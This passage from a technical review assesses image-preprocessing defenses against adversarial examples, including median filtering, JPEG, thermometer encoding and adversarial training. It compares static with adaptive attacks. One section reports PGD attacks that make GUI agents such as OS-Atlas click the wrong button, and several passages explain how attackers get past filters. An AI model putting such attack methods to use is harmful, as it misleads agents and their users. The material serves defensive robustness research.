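| ImageNet, 3 × 3 median | 62.10% | 33% | 41% | 73% |
| ImageNet, non-local | 65.40% | 10% | 25% | 77% |

On photographs, the median filter works better than rounding against all three attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy more. The gap is widest for attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Against the Carlini-Wagner version of such an attack, 4-bit rounding left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 10% or lower, while the 2 × 2 median raised it to at least 85%. On MNIST, rounding works better against gradient-sign attacks. Under the basic iterative method, 1-bit rounding raised accuracy from 9% to 87%, while the 2 × 2 median raised it only to 16%.

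FGSM and PGD change nearly every pixel, so a median filter has no outliers to remove. In a flat patch where the attack moves each pixel up or down by 8 gray levels, the median also shifts by 8, in whichever direction most of the window moved. The filter therefore changes the perturbation's pattern but not its size. If the directions in a 3 × 3 window were independent, the average shift in the direction the attacker chose for each pixel would fall to 27% of its original size (own calculation). Bit-depth reduction leaves that average unchanged when pixel values are evenly spread, which may be why median filtering does better on photographs.

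By the same reasoning, an attacker should be able to get past the filter by perturbing neighboring pixels with the same sign, since the filter leaves such a perturbation almost unchanged in a flat patch. The attacker doesn't need BPDA to find one, because a median filter has a usable gradient, which flows back to the pixel that supplied the median. He et al. used this gradient in their successful attack on the combined detector.

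Median smoothing also accounted for most of that detector's performance on CIFAR-10. The 2 × 2 median filter alone caught 83.6% of successful static attacks, almost as many as the best combination of three filters.

### JPEG compression and blur

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, converts each block into frequency components, and rounds them, more coarsely at lower quality settings. *Feature Squeezing* cites an early test by Kurakin and colleagues in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 16 gray levels. They did not measure how much such heavy compression would reduce accuracy on clean images.

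Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that take a screenshot and an instruction and return click coordinates rather than a class label. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255 with a loss that pushes the predicted click away from the correct button. They then compressed the attacked screenshots at quality 75 or blurred them with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood.

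| Model and filter | Clean accuracy | Attack succeeds, any wrong click | Attack succeeds, chosen wrong click |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Compression itself causes some of the remaining errors. Without any attack, it makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 5.9% of the tasks the model previously got right (own calculation), so the perturbation may account for only about 14 of the 19.61 points.

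These recoveries are large for such mild filters, and the attack itself seems fragile. Screenshots that made OS-Atlas click the wrong place fooled UGround only 17.01% of the time, and screenshots that fooled UGround fooled OS-Atlas 38.56% of the time. A perturbation tuned so closely to one model and one exact image probably fails easily when either changes. If the perturbation's signs were independent, this blur would leave only 20% of the average push in the attacker's direction (own calculation).

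Ran and Zhao state that the attack ignored the filters and that the results do not establish robustness against an attacker who optimizes through them. Blur would be easy for that attacker to optimize through, because the filter is a fixed weighted sum that automatic differentiation handles exactly. JPEG contains a rounding step, so the attacker needs BPDA. Feature Distillation's better result in the 2020 BPDA test is weak evidence that JPEG-style rounding is somewhat harder to attack than pixel rounding.

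### Five transformations on ImageNet

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared reducing images to 3 bits with four other transformations, including JPEG compression at quality 75. They used a ResNet-50 that labels about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly.

*Cropping and rescaling* cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels out of a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions on them. Each crop covers about 16% of the image.

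*Total variation minimization* drops a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image z that agrees with the rest:

minimize ‖(1 − X) ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

X is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and TV(z) is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. The weight λ was 0.03. In the text, pixels with X = 1 are kept, but the formula fits those with X = 0. Because half of the pixels are dropped at random, the choice makes no difference on average.

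*Image quilting* replaces all the original pixels with 5 × 5 patches, choosing a close match for each position from a database of one million patches cut from clean training images.

Guo and colleagues mainly tested against a static attacker, which they call gray-box, who knows the network's weights but is unaware of the defense. They ran FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. Without a defense, these attacks fooled the network in nearly all cases. Cropping restored accuracy to 40–60%, and total variation minimization and quilting restored it to 30–40%. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), total variation minimization and quilting both outperform bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression.

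Training the network on transformed images helped further. The best defense then stopped 90% of attacks, but the attackers had computed their perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, without access to the retrained network. The 90% figure is therefore even weaker evidence than the static figure of how the defense would perform against a knowledgeable attacker.

Guo and colleagues argue that total variation minimization and quilting are hard to circumvent because they are random and have no usable gradient. They criticize other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, but their own argument fits it poorly, since an attacker who knows the transformation can use BPDA and average over the random choices, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the same transformations as examples of gradient obfuscation.

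Wiyatno and colleagues point out that total variation minimization slows every prediction because it solves an optimization problem for each image, and that quilting lowers clean accuracy. According to the 2018 survey, each transformation suits only one kind of data, so an image filter doesn't help a speech recognizer. Cropping appears to be the most accurate of the five against a static attacker, but it requires 30 classifications per image.

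### Changing how the network receives pixel values

#### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. In an example from *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a value of 0.33 encoded at 10 levels becomes 1110000000.

The encoding discards the same information as rounding to evenly spaced levels, but it gives the first layer more freedom. With ordinary pixels, the same weight applies whether the pixel is dark or light. With ten separate entries per pixel, the network can learn a different weight for each step in brightness. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the encoding was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

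An attacker can still push pixels across the encoding's thresholds. With 10 levels and a budget of 0.031, about 31% of evenly spread pixel values can cross a threshold in a given direction (own calculation).

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the original tests gave 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding with adversarial training, both under an iterative attack meant to account for the encoding. Adversarial examples computed on a different, adversarially trained network cut the 80% to 67%, which should have raised doubts about the iterative attack. As a white-box attack, it should have lowered accuracy at least as much, so it was evidently failing to find many of the model's errors.

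Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked thermometer encoding with BPDA and found that the encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard network. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy. A defender who added the encoding to an adversarially trained network would therefore have lowered its accuracy under attack while believing that it had risen by 30 points. *Stochastic Substitute Training* attacks the same defense without BPDA by computing the perturbation on four substitute networks that have gradients.

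#### Learned quantization levels

Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, let the network choose the rounding thresholds during training. True rounding has no slope to learn from, so they used a sum of S-shaped curves, where n is the number of levels and the tₖ are the thresholds:

y = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ 1/(1 + e^(−z(x − tₖ)))

With two levels and a threshold of 0.5, this defense uses the same family of curves that Chen and colleagues used as a substitute when they attacked rounding. Here the curve is the defense itself, so an attacker can differentiate it directly.

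The larger the constant z, the more closely the curve resembles rounding. Khalid and colleagues used 50 for fixed thresholds and 5 for learned ones, which makes the learned version closer to a mild contrast adjustment than to rounding. At z = 50, raising a black pixel to 0.3 changes the output by less than 0.0001. At z = 5, the same change raises the output from 0.076 to 0.269, so 64% of the perturbation remains (own calculation, with a threshold of 0.5).

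The steep version can also mask gradients. For a white pixel at z = 50, y is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Software that computes the slope as z · y · (1 − y) then returns zero, so FGSM does not change the pixel (own calculation).

Quantization with fixed thresholds raised MNIST accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 from 1.48% to 97.51%. Chen and colleagues measured 75.39% for two-level rounding under adaptive PGD at the same ε, which suggests how much testing with single-step FGSM can overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-10, quantization helped little against FGSM, which Khalid and colleagues attribute to the images' sensitivity to rounding errors.

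Their best CIFAR-10 figure, 54% under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, was measured against a restricted attacker. They ran 100 iterations, started the targeted version from only 10 images, and capped each pixel change at 0.1, although the attack doesn't search for perturbations within a per-pixel cap. Raising the cap to 0.2 reduced accuracy sharply. They ran neither PGD nor BPDA, so we don't know how much the learned levels add against an adaptive attacker.

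### A filter modeled on the retina

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* compares a more elaborate smoothing filter with 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression at quality 75 and adversarial training. The filter simulates one light-sensitive cell per pixel. Neighboring cells exchange current in proportion to their voltage difference, which evens out small local variations. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the filter takes each cell's peak voltage and rescales these values to the range 0 to 1.

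Yue and colleagues trained three networks on filtered grayscale CIFAR-10 images. In a second version, they added random black and white pixels to the training images before filtering them. The attacks were FGSM at ε = 0.015 and 30 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03.

| Network with the filter | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, trained with noise | PGD, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.94% | 47.52% | 75.71% | 83.09% |
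| VGG19 | 70.89% | 68.41% | 69.92% | 69.13% |
| Inception V3 | 56.04% | 43.61% | 79.44% | 84.98% |

Rounding and JPEG kept only about 20% under FGSM and 10% under PGD, and training with noise helped them little or made them worse.

In the last two columns, two of the three networks do better against PGD than against FGSM, even though PGD takes 30 steps, has twice the budget and should be the stronger attack. This could have happened because Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation on unfiltered images, using a network trained on filtered ones, and applied the filter afterwards. The perturbations were therefore optimized for images unlike any the network would classify. The retina filter changes an image far more than 3-bit rounding or JPEG does, so its advantage may mostly reflect a larger mismatch between the attacked image and the classified one.

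Their own follow-up supports this. They rewrote the filter as a recurrent network with 600 time steps so that gradients could pass through it. FGSM and PGD then eliminated the gain in robustness, using perturbations that resembled those for an undefended network. Yue and colleagues argue that the brain sends no feedback to the retina, so the real visual system may benefit from a filter that gradients can't pass through. Even if this is true of animals, it doesn't help someone defending software, because an attacker can copy the filter and differentiate it.

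The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven. Adversarial training beat JPEG and rounding in these tests even though it was tested against a stronger attack. The adversarially trained network has no filter in front of it, so the perturbation is computed on exactly the function that classifies the image.

The paper prints its rounding formula as round(2^N · i / 2^N), which cancels to round(i), so anyone repeating the test with it would get a pure black-and-white image. The code presumably divides after rounding, which gives nine levels when N = 3, one more than standard 3-bit rounding.

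### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To use one as a defense, the defender adds enough random noise to the image to mask a small perturbation, and the model then removes the noise before classification. Unlike a median filter, the model has learned what images usually look like, so it can restore plausible detail.

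Purification involves randomness and a very long computation, two of the three causes of masked gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe. A fair test has to pass gradients through every denoising step and average them over many random draws, which takes a great deal of memory and time. A tester who shortens the calculation or draws the noise only once weakens the attack, so the measured accuracy is too high (own reasoning). The defender also needs more computation, since each image must pass through a large network many times before it is classified.

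### Adversarial training

Xie (2019), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, called adversarial training the state of the art against white-box attacks. Xie's method denoised the features inside the network rather than the pixels, and still relied on adversarial training to set the weights.

Training on PGD examples serves as the baseline because the resulting networks keep most of their accuracy under stronger attacks. Even attacks with 1,000 restarts have typically lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points. BPDA, by contrast, reduced the accuracy of several preprocessing defenses from respectable levels to almost zero. Networks trained on FGSM examples also don't hold up as well as those trained on PGD examples.

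Robust accuracy has also improved. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2017, and the best network that Salvatore and colleagues compared in 2026 exceeded 71%. The RobustBench leaderboard tests entries with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and a random search that doesn't use gradients.

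Even a network at 71% gets more than a quarter of attacked images wrong, at a budget that people barely notice. The other costs are considerable:

- Clean accuracy falls, by about eight points on CIFAR-10 in the tests of Chen and colleagues and by less than one on MNIST.
- Training takes much longer. With a seven-step attack, every update needs eight gradient computations instead of one, and with the 30-step attack that Yue and colleagues used it needs 31 (own arithmetic). Prediction is as fast as before.
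- The protection may stop at the budget used in training. An MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 kept only 14.84% accuracy in *Feature Squeezing* when PGD had a budget of 0.4.

A defender who expects attackers to learn about the defense should start with adversarial training and add a filter only if it improves the result under an adaptive test. If retraining is impossible and the adversarial images were made elsewhere, as when someone reuses old ones, a median filter or JPEG compression takes little compute and may help a good deal.

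### Combining rounding with training

Xu, Evans and Qi applied 1-bit rounding to the inputs of adversarially trained MNIST networks and ran static attacks on all 10,000 test images. Under PGD at ε = 0.4, accuracy was 87.60% with rounding alone, 14.84% with adversarial training alone, and 94.21% with both.

The combination looks so strong because of the perturbation budget. At ε = 0.4, rounding still returns black and white pixels to their original values, so the robust network has to handle only the gray pixels that crossed the threshold. Without rounding, the perturbation is larger than any the network was trained on. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, adversarial training alone did better than rounding alone, so the large gap is limited to budgets between 0.3 and 0.5.

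The BPDA results of Chen and colleagues also show a gain from the combination on MNIST, but only a doubtful 1.6 points on CIFAR-10.

Rounding can also be used in training instead of as an input filter. Addepalli and colleagues trained networks to give similar outputs for a full-depth image and a coarsened copy of it. A network that learns this should rely less on the fine detail that small perturbations alter. The method needs no adversarial examples during training, so each update takes about two passes instead of eight or more (own estimate). The finished network classifies ordinary images without rounding them, so its gradients stay available and it can be tested directly with PGD. However, coarsening moves pixels in directions unrelated to the loss, whereas adversarial training searches for the worst direction, so coarsening should protect less per image.

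### Static and adaptive results side by side

The results below come from tests with different networks and attack budgets, so they cannot be used to rank the defenses. Each arrow goes from the result without the defense to the result with it. A dash means the sources discussed above give no comparable figure.

| Defense and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, static attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
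|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding, CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 93.11% | 8% → 29% (basic iterative, 2 gray levels) | 4.20% → 6.72% (2/255) |
| 2 × 2 median, CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 89.29% | 8% → 56% (basic iterative, 2 gray levels) | — (with 1-bit rounding on MNIST, every attack succeeded) |
| JPEG, OS-Atlas screenshots | 84.20% → 79.25% | 25% → 80% of tasks solved before the attack (16/255) | — |
| Total variation or quilting, ImageNet | — | 30–40% with the defense | 0% for the strongest of the five transformations |
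| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | — | 67% (examples from another network, 0.031) | Below the 50% of adversarial training alone (0.031) |
| Retina filter, ResNet50, gray CIFAR-10 | — | 47.52% (PGD, 0.03) | Gain lost, no figure given |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 95.01% → 87.25% | No filter to ignore | 45.50% (8/255); over 71% for the best network in 2026 |
| Adversarial training with 4-bit rounding, CIFAR-10 | 95.01% → 87.09% | — | 47.11% (8/255) |
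| Adversarial training with 1-bit rounding, MNIST | 99.17% → 98.18% | 94.21% (PGD, 0.4) | 97.32% (0.3) |
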